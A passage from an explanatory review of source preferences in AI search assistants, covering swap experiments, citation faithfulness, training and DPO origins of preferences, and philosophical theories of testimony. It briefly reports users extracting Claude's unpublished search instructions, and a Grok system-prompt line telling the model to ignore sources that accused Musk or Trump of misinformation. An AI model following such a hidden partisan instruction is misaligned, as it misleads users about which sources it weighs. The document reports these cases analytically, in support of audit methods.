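In the second test, each model had to choose between two matched items, one from a preferred source and one from an avoided source. Song and colleagues kept the text the same and swapped the web addresses, showing each version in both orders. Since every item appeared under both addresses and in both positions, only the displayed source could make a model consistently favour one source over the other.

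All 12 models chose an item more often when it had the preferred address. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for shopping, 9 to 21 for research papers and 3 to 24 for hotels, though three of the hotel results could easily be due to chance. In shopping, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the item with the preferred address 63.5% of the time and the other item 36.5%, a difference of 27 points. The effect may be larger here than in the original task because the models had to choose exactly one item.

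Monaco and colleagues found a similar effect with invented brands. Four models ranked five product pages, and a page ranked lower under an invented brand than under its real one. Rewriting a page's text in a style meant to appeal to AI systems made almost no difference.

### Missing information

The models' explanations suggested that they had these preferences partly because they used the source to infer missing information. For example, when a request set a price limit and neither extract gave a price, a model might choose the Walmart item because Walmart is usually cheap.

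Song and colleagues tested this with five models and pairs of products. In one version they added the same suitable price to both products. In another they left out the price but told the model that the web address was unrelated to price. In a third they told the model that the avoided retailer usually has low prices. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred source's product.

| | No change | Same price added | Told address is unrelated to price | Told avoided retailer is cheap |
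|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped in every case, but only the two smallest models changed by more than about 7 points. Missing prices therefore explain some of the preference, but most of it remains unexplained in the larger models. Other details that a short extract leaves out, such as delivery costs or returns, may account for part of the rest.

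Telling the models that the address was irrelevant had almost no effect, as with earlier studies' mild requests to ignore prestige or avoid political bias. Telling them that the avoided retailer was cheap worked better, but this replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and it requires knowing in advance which retailer the model avoids.

Relying on the source is not always a mistake when information is missing. Among each model's 20 most common sources, those whose items met more of users' requirements on average also had higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.78. The models may have learned a real difference in quality and then applied it to pairs where it didn't hold. Song and colleagues were able to create such a preference through training, but the correlations don't show how the existing preferences arose.

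### How far this applies to factual claims

A model that finds two suitable shirts can show both, but if one source says the recycling centre closes at noon and another says 4 p.m. on the same day, at most one is right. An extract can show that a shirt is washable, whoever sells it. It usually can't show that a closing time is correct, so who published it also counts as evidence. A preference for certain publishers that distorts a choice between shirts might therefore be sensible when choosing between closing times.

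Searching for research papers is the closest of the three tasks to answering a factual question, but the models only had to judge whether a paper was on topic, not whether its findings were true. The effect of swapping addresses also varied so much between shopping and hotels that these percentages should not be applied to news or medical claims.

The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over. Schuster and colleagues had already found that, when the experimenter supplies the documents, source labels change which of two conflicting facts a model accepts. Song and colleagues show that displayed sources also matter among the varied results of a real search.

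For political questions, the search step may matter more than the model's choice among the results. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 3,861 answers about American and Japanese parties from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It classified sources by how hard it would be for an attacker to publish on them. When answers cited few primary sources, the search results also tended to contain few primary sources and more sources that are easy to publish on.

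Mochizuki and colleagues conclude that the search step shapes the mix of sources more than the model's preferences do. But a model mostly cites pages it has retrieved, so the pages it cites would resemble the pages it retrieves even if it had strong preferences. They also count query writing as part of the search step, although the model writes the queries.

Song and colleagues' method could be adapted to factual questions. For the recycling centre, an auditor could save real search results, match pages by date and by how fully they state the opening hours, rotate their order, and then hide or swap the publishers. Hiding a publisher would be harder than hiding a shop, because a page that begins "We have changed our Saturday hours" is recognisably the council's even after the auditor deletes the name.

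### Publishers that block crawlers or sell access

A model can't choose a page that its publisher has kept from the search tool. During Xu and colleagues' study, publishers could use the "noindex" and "nosnippet" instructions to restrict the use of their pages in AI Overviews, but these also affected how the pages appeared in Google's ordinary results. Publishers that used them may therefore be missing or under-represented in both the AI Overviews and the first-page results that the study compared.

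A publisher can block one company's crawler and admit another's, or license text to one company that its rivals can't get. Blocking, licensing or a difference in ranking could explain why Reddit dominated ChatGPT's search results and was absent from Claude's, but the chat logs don't show which it was.

Citation rates correct for only part of this problem. If the engine never returned the *Gazette*, the paper's citation rate is 0 out of 0, and the auditor should report "not retrieved" instead of 0%. Partial access is harder to spot. If the search tool can show the model only the *Gazette*'s headlines, the model will probably cite its pages less often because it sees little to cite. In Jiang and colleagues' data, cited pages did tend to have longer excerpts.

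An auditor should compare outlets whose excerpts are of similar length, and record each site's crawler rules and any announced licences on the date of the audit. Without that record, a new licence that leads to an outlet being cited more often could be mistaken for a change in the model.

### Citations that did not shape the answer

Even a complete list of retrieved and cited pages doesn't show which ones the model used. A citation is *correct* if the page supports the claim beside it, and *faithful* if the model relied on the page to make the claim. A citation would be correct but unfaithful if the model recalled the closing time from its training, wrote "noon", and then attached a newspaper story that happened to agree.

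Most audits of live products can check only correctness. Xu and colleagues split the AI Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared them with the cited pages. They found that 11.0% lacked proper support, including 7.0% that no cited page mentioned and 2.7% that a cited page contradicted. Their software did not read social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the share lacking support would fall to 5.3%. Support for claims was largely unrelated to source quality, so citing better sites would not by itself fix the problem.

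In the chat logs and API tests, Amani and colleagues found that only 30% to 46% of claims matched the page cited immediately after them. Others matched a page cited elsewhere in the answer or a page the answer did not cite. At least 15% matched nothing the search had returned.

To test faithfulness, an auditor has to change the page and ask the question again. If the newspaper story now gives the closing time as 1 p.m. and the chatbot still answers "noon" with a link to that story, the story did not determine the answer. An auditor can run this test when supplying the documents or replaying saved search results, but usually not in a live product.

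Observational data can show a link between the listed sources and a model's answers without separating the search engine's choices from the model's. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, analysed 34,960 answers from GPT and Gemini collected by a firm that tracks brands' visibility in AI answers. When the model's search queries did not name a brand, GPT mentioned the brand in 2.8% of answers if its website was not among the listed sources and 49.0% if it was. For Gemini, the figures were 3.8% and 58.4%. A similar gap appeared between repeated runs of the same question.

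The presence of a brand's website in the source list doesn't show that the website caused the mention. The list contains the sources attached to the answer, so the model might have chosen the brand first and added its website afterwards. Tannenbaum describes the results as predictive, not causal.

In a test from the same paper, ChatGPT answered 16 questions ten times each with web search available. For four of the questions, it cited no sources in any run, though established brands could still appear in the answers. A citation profile would contain nothing from those 40 answers.

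## Tracing source preferences to training data and developer instructions

Swapping source names can show that a model has a preference, but not where the preference came from. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents (pretraining). They then train it to give better responses (post-training) and add written instructions to each conversation. A preference for government agencies over forums could come from any of these steps.

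The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change one step and keep the others the same. Most of those experiments use small models and invented facts. Evidence about the models people actually use is mostly correlational.

### What web text contains and what filters keep

Most pretraining text comes from the web, and a small share of sites can supply much of it. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, a public replica of the data OpenAI used to train GPT-2. The original consisted of pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In the replica, 1% of the 311,000 sites supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with 1.5% of the documents each.

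Larger collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and developers discard much of it with quality filters. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages like those in GPT-2's data from randomly chosen web pages. A page scored well if its wording resembled that of the first group, whether or not the page was accurate.

Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. Among opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food, and words such as "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter's scores did not correspond to ratings of news sources' factual accuracy.

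A filter like this would tend to keep professional news and drop first-person posts, but newer filters use other criteria. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them. The FineWeb-Edu filter predicts how educational a large language model would judge a page to be. The DCLM filter selects pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations. FineWeb-Edu favoured roughly the same subjects and formats as a mix of pages designed to raise scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. That mix contained extra academic writing but also extra question-and-answer forums, so filtering doesn't always reduce the share of forum pages.

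This evidence is correlational. Filters change which sources a model is trained on, and models favour some of the sources that filters keep, but neither study compared the source preferences of models trained on differently filtered text. A model could also be trained on a lot of BBC journalism without learning to treat the BBC as more credible than other outlets.

### Names that appear near "journalistic standards"

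Khan and colleagues' news experiments asked models which story had higher journalistic standards, so the researchers also tested whether the models simply favoured outlets whose names often appeared near that phrase in their training text. They counted how often each outlet's name occurred with "journalistic standards" in ten widely used pretraining collections.

The counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News appeared with the phrase in many documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it in fewer but ranked high. The counts also varied substantially between collections.

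The result rules out very little, because the count includes criticism such as "Fox News fell short of journalistic standards" along with praise. The count also covers only one phrase, and OpenAI does not publish the training data for the GPT models in the study. A better test would separate favourable mentions from unfavourable ones and include other ways of describing good reporting.

Khan and colleagues found that models with strong preferences tended to rank sources similarly. They suggest this may be because the models learned from much of the same web text. That is plausible, but similar post-training could have the same effect.

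### Learning which sources agree with other texts

A model might learn to favour a source because the source's claims usually match other documents. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this by fine-tuning models on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people. Each person had two sets of details, such as birth date and employer, each written in a different style. They then checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability.

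Llama 2 7B favoured the newspaper-style version over the social media version 60.7% of the time and over the novel-style version 63.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. It showed almost no preference between newspapers and scientific reports (50.3%). It also favoured correctly spelled text over misspelled text (59.5%). The preference for newspapers remained when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't simply matching their style.

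To find out how such preferences could arise, Li and colleagues attributed the biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For example, a newspaper in the first group reports that Olivia Hamilton was born in Toronto, and one in the second group reports Tokyo. Of ten more texts that name no source, nine support Toronto and one supports Tokyo. The model reads many cases like this, as well as cases about other people that include only the two conflicting newspaper reports.

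In those other cases, the newspaper's name is the only basis for favouring either version. The model still gave a higher probability to the version from the first group of papers. This preference grew as the supporting texts became more one-sided and nearly disappeared when they were evenly split.

The same method could remove or reverse a preference the model already had. The preference for newspapers vanished when newspaper-style and novel-style biographies had equal support, and the model came to favour novels when the novel-style ones had nine times as much.

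This is causal evidence about fine-tuning, because the researchers varied how often each kind of source agreed with the other texts and the preference changed with it. They did not run the experiment in pretraining, which would have cost far more. If pretraining works the same way, a newspaper could gain credibility with a model just because other sites copy its stories.

### Learning to rely on a reliable tag

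*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) tested whether a source's past reliability affects how much a model learns from that source's later statements. The experiments used random strings of letters as sources, so that the model could not have already learned anything about them.

In the first of the experiment's two stages, the researchers replaced the names of famous people with made-up aliases. One tag marked correct definitions, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", and the training data also contained questions about xyz with answers that fitted Cleopatra. A second tag marked misleading definitions, such as "abc is Socrates", where the answers about abc did not fit Socrates.

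In the second stage, the researchers trained the model on correct definitions of new aliases, half with each tag. This time the training data included no questions or answers to show which tag was reliable. When the researchers later asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Since the tags were random strings, the difference must have come from the first stage. The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*, because the model learns how much to learn from each source without any training designed for that purpose.

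When the tags were imperfect, with the reliable one right in 95% of cases and the unreliable one wrong in 95%, the model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional false definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional true ones. The source's reputation outweighed the evidence in the training data about the particular claim.

One possible mechanism involves the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how each of the model's parameters should change to reduce its error on an example. For a definition with gradient d and a question about the same alias with gradient q, the alignment is

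alignment = (d · q) / (|d| × |q|)

An alignment near 1 means that learning the definition would also improve the answer to the question, and an alignment near 0 means that learning it would make little difference. After the first stage of training, alignment was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag than for those with the unreliable tag. The model could therefore learn more from definitions with the reliable tag without checking which tag a definition had carried when answering the question.

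The researchers consider this only part of an explanation. The effect weakened when they trained on larger batches, as the theory predicts, but the model's general performance also got worse. One result remains unexplained: when asked directly whom an alias referred to, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag.

The effect also disappeared when the researchers put the definitions in the same prompt as the questions. They expected this, because the model could then read the definitions instead of storing them. But audits usually put the conflicting documents in the prompt, so this mechanism may be better at explaining which facts a model remembers than which document it follows.

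### Placing a website's address before its text

Real training text can carry a similar tag, such as the address of the website it came from. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied how such a tag affects the amount a model remembers. They trained models on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of information each model stored per parameter.

A model trained only on useful biographies, with 100 exposures to each fact, stored about 1 bit per parameter. Adding seven times as much "junk" text, biographies of 100 million other people who each appeared far less than once on average, cut the model's storage of the useful facts by a factor of about 20. Putting a special marker before every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of about 2, and with 300 exposures to each fact, the marker eliminated the loss.

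Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. They conclude that models can identify which sites are rich in knowledge without being told, and learn more from them. The experiment shows that the marker caused better learning, but "useful" meant only that the facts came up repeatedly. The junk biographies were no less true than the others. The result therefore concerns which sources a model remembers, rather than which it believes when two disagree.

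Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained models on documents from real websites, putting the site's address before each document for the first 90% of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test score of an ordinary one while using a third less text.

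This gain did not depend on the names themselves. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average score was still 56.7%. The model only needed a marker showing which documents came from the same site. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to prioritise useful sites, or may simply organise its training text by site without learning anything about quality.

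The addresses also affected the finished model's answers. On a set of common-sense questions, it scored 54.7% with no address in front of the question, 60.9% with the address of the trivia site FactMonster, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive content. The researchers ran each experiment only once, so the small drop for 4chan may be due to chance.

This is causal evidence that a site's name can change what a model writes, but it doesn't quite show that the model trusts or distrusts the site. In an audit, "4chan" identifies the source of a claim, whereas here it identifies the kind of page the model is continuing, so the model could write worse answers because it is imitating the site. Models may learn some of these associations even without addresses added to their training text. Putting Wikipedia's address before the text also made an ordinary model's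 output less toxic, although the effect was larger for the model trained with addresses.

Later work suggests that the web address is useful because it is specific. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a score for how educational each document was. A detailed score sped up training about as much as the full address did, and a model trained with it needed only 60 billion tokens (short pieces of text) to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. A score with only three levels made no noticeable difference. Using the address and the detailed score together gave no lasting benefit over using just one, perhaps because they carry some of the same information.

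Training with such labels can also make models worse at inferring hidden properties of a text from a short passage, as *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages. If the same is true of real web pages, a model trained with web addresses might be worse at judging a short search extract that doesn't show its source.

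### Two models from the same base

Post-training can change source preferences even when pretraining is identical. Khan and colleagues compared two models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Meta had trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek had trained the other on text produced by its reasoning model, R1. Their source preferences differed markedly.

Because the models share a base, the difference must have arisen after pretraining. The comparison can't show which part of post-training caused it, because the two companies used different data and methods. It also doesn't show that pretraining is unimportant. Khan and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study, which concluded that most reasoning biases in language models, such as anchoring, take shape in pretraining.

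Meta's instruction-following model and Tulu 3 8B, another pair built on the same base, had similar preferences in Song and colleagues' search experiments. The table shows their preference scores in percentage points.

| Source | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | +6 | +5 |
| Walmart | +12 | +11 |
| Booking.com | +7 | +9 |
| Expedia | −3 | −9 |
| Facebook | −19 | −28 |
| arXiv | +16 | +19 |
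| Medium | −5 | −5 |

Models from other companies mostly preferred and avoided the same sites, which makes the agreement weaker evidence for pretraining. The two studies also used different tasks and sources. Together, they suggest that post-training can change source preferences a great deal but doesn't always do so. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that two models built on the same base have the same preferences.

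### Teaching a model to prefer a shop

Song and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how post-training could create a source preference. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as better. For each pair, training reduces

L = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse))])

where p is the probability the model now gives a response, p₀ is the probability it gave before training, β controls how strongly the method responds to the difference, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The loss falls as the better response becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Nothing in the formula indicates why a response is better, so the model can learn to rely on any feature that helps to predict it.

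In this experiment, the better response always chose the product that met more of a shopper's requirements. The researchers invented pairs of shops, with names such as Kelto and Varnis, and attached the names to real product descriptions. They varied how often one shop, the target, had the better product. After training on 5,000 pairs, three small models chose between products that met the requirements equally well.

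The researchers repeated the experiment with Amazon as the target against eBay, Etsy and AliExpress. The table gives the range of results across the models and, for Amazon, across its three rivals as well.

| Target shop had the better product in training | Invented target chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49–51% | 54–63% |
| 50% of pairs | 49–51% | 50–52% |
| 80% of pairs | 70–75% | 78–83% |
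| 20% of pairs | 24–29% | 18–25% |

The models could have learned the task perfectly by looking only at the products, and nobody had marked a response as better because of the shop. Even when the target shop usually had the better product, always choosing it would have been wrong in a fifth of the pairs, yet the models still learned to favour its name.

The experiment tests causation, because only the link between the shop's name and the better product changed. It shows that ordinary preference training can produce a source preference, but not that the existing preference for Amazon arose this way. The models might have learned that preference from reviews, advertisements or news stories during pretraining.

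The result from balanced training is the more practical one, because the training almost removed an existing preference. To use this method on news, a developer would need examples in which each outlet is right and wrong equally often. But some outlets are more accurate than others, so a model trained on such data might lose a useful signal along with an unfair one. The experiment also doesn't show whether balancing Amazon against three rivals would affect how the model treats other shops.

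A developer can also change source preferences while trying to fix something else, as happened when Schuster and colleagues trained a model to disregard repeated claims. A source audit is therefore worth repeating after any further training, even training unrelated to sources.

### Rules that developers write down

Some of the ranking may come from explicit instructions. Developers place a set of written instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and some of these instructions concern sources.

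xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025. A version from that July told Grok to look for sources representing all sides when analysing current events, and to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". In February 2025, users had found a different instruction in Grok's prompt. It told the model to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee for adding it without approval.

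These two instructions would affect an audit differently. The February instruction excluded sources because of a particular claim, so a newspaper might disappear from answers about Musk but still appear in answers about the weather. The July instruction applied to opinions in the media generally and did not rank outlets. If Grok followed it, an auditor might see less trust in newspapers' commentary but no change in how Grok treated their factual reports.

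Anthropic has given its chatbot, Claude, something closer to a ranking of sources. In May 2025, users extracted search instructions from Claude that were missing from the system prompt Anthropic had published. In these instructions, Anthropic told Claude to favour original sources, such as company blogs, peer-reviewed papers and government sites, over sites that collect other people's material, and to skip forums unless they were specifically relevant.

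That order resembles the one in Schuster and colleagues' experiments, where models ranked government agencies above social media users with no such instruction in their prompts. The instruction might therefore strengthen a preference the model already has, or have no effect on it.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how the company's models should behave, a model should not by default obey instructions it finds in a web page or other retrieved text. This rule protects users from hidden commands, but it doesn't cover whether the model should believe the page's claims, so a model could follow it perfectly and still accept a false closing time from the page.

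A published instruction shows what a developer wanted, but not what the model does. In the experiments described earlier, specific instructions tended to change models' choices more than mild requests to be fair did, so "skip forums" seems more likely to have an effect than "assume the media are biased". The experiments tested neither instruction.

Comparing Grok with Claude would not settle the question, because the two differ in their training and search engines as well as their prompts. An auditor could instead give one model the same conflicting documents with and without the published instruction, and swap the source names in both versions. The effect of the instruction is then

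effect = source preference with the instruction − source preference without it

This test has to run through the API, where the auditor controls the system prompt. Running it without the company's own prompt would measure the preferences that came from training, but could miss any that the developer had written into the chatbot.

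## What theories of testimony require before a source is trusted

Whether anyone should follow a ranking of sources depends on testimonial warrant, the entitlement to believe a claim on a source's word. Knowing where the ranking came from does not show whether that warrant exists. Philosophers use "testimony" for any serious assertion meant to inform, so a council's timetable and a forum post both count. Their theories are about human speakers and hearers, and differ on how much a hearer has to know about a speaker before believing them. Each theory also has consequences for how a person should rank sources.

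### Reasons to think the speaker reliable

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote that "there is no species of reasoning more common" or more useful than reasoning from other people's reports (quoted in Gelfert, *Testimony*, 2018). He thought people are right to trust reports because experience has shown them that reports are usually accurate. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces testimony to perception, memory and inference.

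According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons, not ultimately based on testimony, to think what a source says is reliable. The hearer must also have no undefeated defeater. A defeater is information that removes the entitlement to believe the source, and further information can defeat it.

Some reductionists look for evidence that testimony in general is reliable. When a friend says he has a puppy, the hearer reasons that most of what people say is true, so the friend probably has one. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in 1992 that nobody can collect this evidence alone. Someone who checks Alice's report by asking Bill then has to check Bill. Nobody has time to personally confirm more than a small part of what they have heard about history, medicine or biology.

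In *Against Gullibility*, Elizabeth Fricker (1994) agrees that this general project is hopeless but argues that it is unnecessary, because a hearer only needs reasons to trust a particular speaker about a particular statement on a particular occasion. Fricker calls a speaker trustworthy about a statement if the statement is sincere and the speaker is competent. Competent here means that if the speaker sincerely made the statement on that occasion, it would be true.

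Fricker rejects any general right to presume that a speaker is trustworthy, because people lie and make honest mistakes too often. If a significant share of statements are false, it isn't rational to believe one merely because somebody made it.

On Fricker's account, a hearer can ask a stranger the time without investigating them first, but must stay alert for signs that the speaker is untrustworthy. While staying alert, the hearer can assume the speaker is sincere, and people often detect insincerity from tone and manner without being able to say how. The hearer can assume competence only on subjects that nearly everyone gets right, such as their own name, what they had for breakfast or a familiar object in front of them. On harder subjects, the hearer needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances.

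A ranking that met these standards would change with the subject. In the recycling-centre example, the forum user who saw staff shut the gates at 3 last weekend is reporting an everyday perception, and even a stranger counts as competent to do that. The same user doesn't automatically count as competent to explain why the council changed its hours. A rule that always ranks forum users below councils would ignore this difference. But a written post hides the writer's tone and manner, so a reader is less likely than a listener to notice a lie.

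The reasons for trusting a source must also come from outside that source. If a reader doubts the council's website, a line on it saying that the timetable is up to date does not help, but a few visits that matched the timetable would. Fricker accepts track records as evidence but prefers an explanation of why a speaker would be right, because the explanation can show when the record stops being a good guide. For instance, a normally reliable person may be a poor source on a matter in which they are emotionally involved.

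Fricker also separates trust in the speaker from the plausibility of the claim. When a reliable friend reports seeing flying saucers, the hearer should weigh their prior estimate of the friend's reliability against everything that makes flying saucers unlikely. A hearer who also lowers that estimate because the claim is strange counts the same evidence twice. A ranking of sources should therefore record how much to trust each one before anyone has read what it says on the point at issue.

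The main objection to reductionism is that it makes warrant too hard to get. A three-year-old learns a great deal from parents but has checked very little of it. A traveller in an unfamiliar country seems entitled to follow a passer-by's directions despite knowing almost nothing about that person or how honest people there tend to be. Some philosophers also cite evidence from social psychology that people are not very good at detecting false statements, which would undermine the monitoring that Fricker relies on.

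Reductionists have replies to each of these objections. Fricker later proposed that young children can accept what they hear without positive reasons, while adults need them. The philosopher Tim Kenyon argues that the situation itself gives the traveller more information than it seems to. For example, the passer-by has little to gain by lying and probably knows the street. Other researchers report psychological evidence that people monitor speakers better than the critics claim. That dispute is unresolved, and Fricker's position is weaker if the critics are right.

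### Trust unless there is a reason not to

Non-reductionists reverse the burden of proof, holding that a hearer may believe what someone says unless there is a reason not to. Thomas Reid argued that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. If so, testimony is a basic source of warrant, as perception is. C. A. J. Coady argued for a similar conclusion. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* describes his argument as an attempt to show that a public language would be impossible unless testimony were reliable.

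Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) contains the best-known version, the Acceptance Principle. Under this principle, a hearer who understands a claim that someone presents as true is entitled to accept it unless there are stronger reasons not to. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, notes that for Burge the force of this entitlement does not come from sense experience, so the hearer doesn't need to have observed that people usually tell the truth. Burge's argument for the principle doesn't depend on observation either. Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, raises three significant doubts about that argument.

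This theory depends almost entirely on what counts as a defeater. In one of Goldman's examples, a driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone nearby describing the make and colour of each passing car. The driver is entitled to believe the descriptions at first, but loses that entitlement if he or she then looks up and sees that the speaker is blindfolded and facing away from the road.

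The blindfold is strong evidence that the speaker can't know. Fricker points out that a defeater could also be weaker and only raise a question, as a timetable with no date does. A hearer may believe a great deal if only strong evidence of unreliability can defeat trust, but if any doubt is enough, the default will often fail and the hearer will have to look into the source.

Under non-reductionism, a reader needs a reason to rank a source low. A reader can't put an anonymous forum user last just because the user has no credentials, since an absence of reasons to trust is not a defeater. The reader would need evidence that anonymous users are often wrong about opening hours, or that this user has a motive to mislead. Reductionists would require positive evidence before giving the user any credence on a difficult subject.

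Critics say this policy permits gullibility. Elizabeth Fricker gives the example of an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website, whom a reader has no particular reason to doubt. In Jennifer Lackey's more extreme example, someone sees aliens drop a notebook. It appears to say, in English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no evidence against the report, but also has no idea whether aliens tell the truth, or even whether the marks mean what they would in English, so believing the report seems irrational.

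Some non-reductionists reply by adding a condition. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson, for example, hold that a hearer must watch for defeaters, so that the hearer would notice any signs of unreliability. Fricker answers that a duty to keep watching for such signs hardly differs from a duty to assess the speaker. If so, the careful versions of the two theories are closer than they appear. The theories still differ on cases like the notebook, in which a careful search finds no evidence for or against the source's reliability.

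The difference matters less when sources contradict one another. Goldman points out that a hearer with a default right to believe each of two speakers still can't believe both if their claims are incompatible, and has to choose using evidence about the speakers or about what other people say. A ranking that decides between conflicting claims therefore needs supporting evidence under either theory. Default trust mainly helps a hearer who has only one source.

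### A reliable speaker and a reasonable hearer

Lackey's own theory sets conditions on both the hearer and the speaker. The hearer needs some positive reasons, but they only have to be good enough that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, which is less than reductionists demand. The speaker has to be a reliable reporter in fact, whether or not the hearer can show it. The weaker condition on hearers is meant to let young children learn from their parents while still ruling out the alien notebook.

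The speaker's statements, rather than their beliefs, have to be reliable. Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but follows the textbooks and tells the class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey argues that the pupils can come to know this from the lesson even though the teacher doesn't know it. Likewise, the clerk who updates the council's website need not have thought about the recycling centre, as long as the office's procedure reliably puts the right hours online.

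Lackey's theory requires both a reliable source and good reasons to trust it, so a ranking can fail in two ways. A reader might have good reasons to put the council first when its website is in fact badly out of date. Another reader might put the newspaper first because of its attractive typeface and only happen to choose the more accurate source.

An objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against a related group of theories also applies to the requirement on the speaker. Suppose Rebecca says traffic is bad on one motorway and Umar says another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the hearer has no way to know this and no reason to prefer either. It seems odd that the hearer could be justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar.

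Defenders of a condition on the speaker can answer with a pair of cases from Goldberg. Wilma has long known Fred to be reliable, and Fred tells her that Barney was at a conference all day. In one case Fred knows this, and in the other he made it up but it happens to be true. Wilma has the same evidence both times, but she seems to gain knowledge only in the first case, so something about the speaker must matter. These cases support a speaker condition for knowledge more strongly than one for reasonable belief, because someone could accept that Wilma is equally reasonable in both, and say the same about the person who listens to Rebecca and Umar.

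### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Goldman sets these general theories aside and asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice lacks the expertise to settle the dispute directly. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which criticizes this whole line of research, accepts that a novice who tries to do so is unlikely to succeed. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about the experts themselves that the novice could use instead.

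A novice choosing between two experts can start with their arguments. Many of the premises will be *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot judge whether they are true. The novice can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman treats this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise. But a well-coached witness who knows little can easily fake this with quick, fluent answers, so confident writing is a poor reason to rank a source highly.

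Agreement from other experts is a second kind of evidence, and its weight depends on how those experts came to agree. Credentials are a third kind. A degree or professional licence reflects the judgement of the people who assessed the expert's training, so it is only as reliable as the standards they applied.

The fourth kind is evidence of interests and biases. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a reason for caution, though it doesn't prove distortion, since companies might choose to fund studies of their more promising drugs. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for a novice to detect, because the other experts they might consult share it too.

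Goldman thinks that the fifth kind of evidence, an expert's track record, may be the best. He argues that novices can sometimes check an expert's past answers without being experts themselves, because a question can be esoteric at one time and easy at another. In 2001, only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day itself anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea how to fix an engine can tell whether it runs after a mechanic has worked on it.

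If someone repeatedly gets such questions right, and each has many possible wrong answers, luck is an unlikely explanation. The novice can then also give more weight to people whom this expert trained or recommends. Track records can thus support credentials, which would otherwise rest only on one expert's opinion of another.

A person who ranks government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals, is mostly using something like credentials. On Goldman's account, that is reasonable if there is some check on how often each kind of source has been right about similar questions. For the recycling centre, anyone can check by going to look at the gates. For many questions, people can't make such a check. Goldman admits that a juror, for instance, can't leave the courtroom to research the past accuracy of rival expert witnesses.

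### When the less reliable sources are more numerous

Even a perfectly justified ranking of sources doesn't settle what to believe when one good source disagrees with several weaker ones. Suppose a recycling centre closes at either noon or 4 p.m., and both are equally likely before checking any source. A source that is right 90% of the time gives noon, while several sources that are each right 70% of the time give 4 p.m. These rates are the same whichever time is correct.

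The strength of a report is its *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(source says noon | noon is right) / P(source says noon | noon is wrong)

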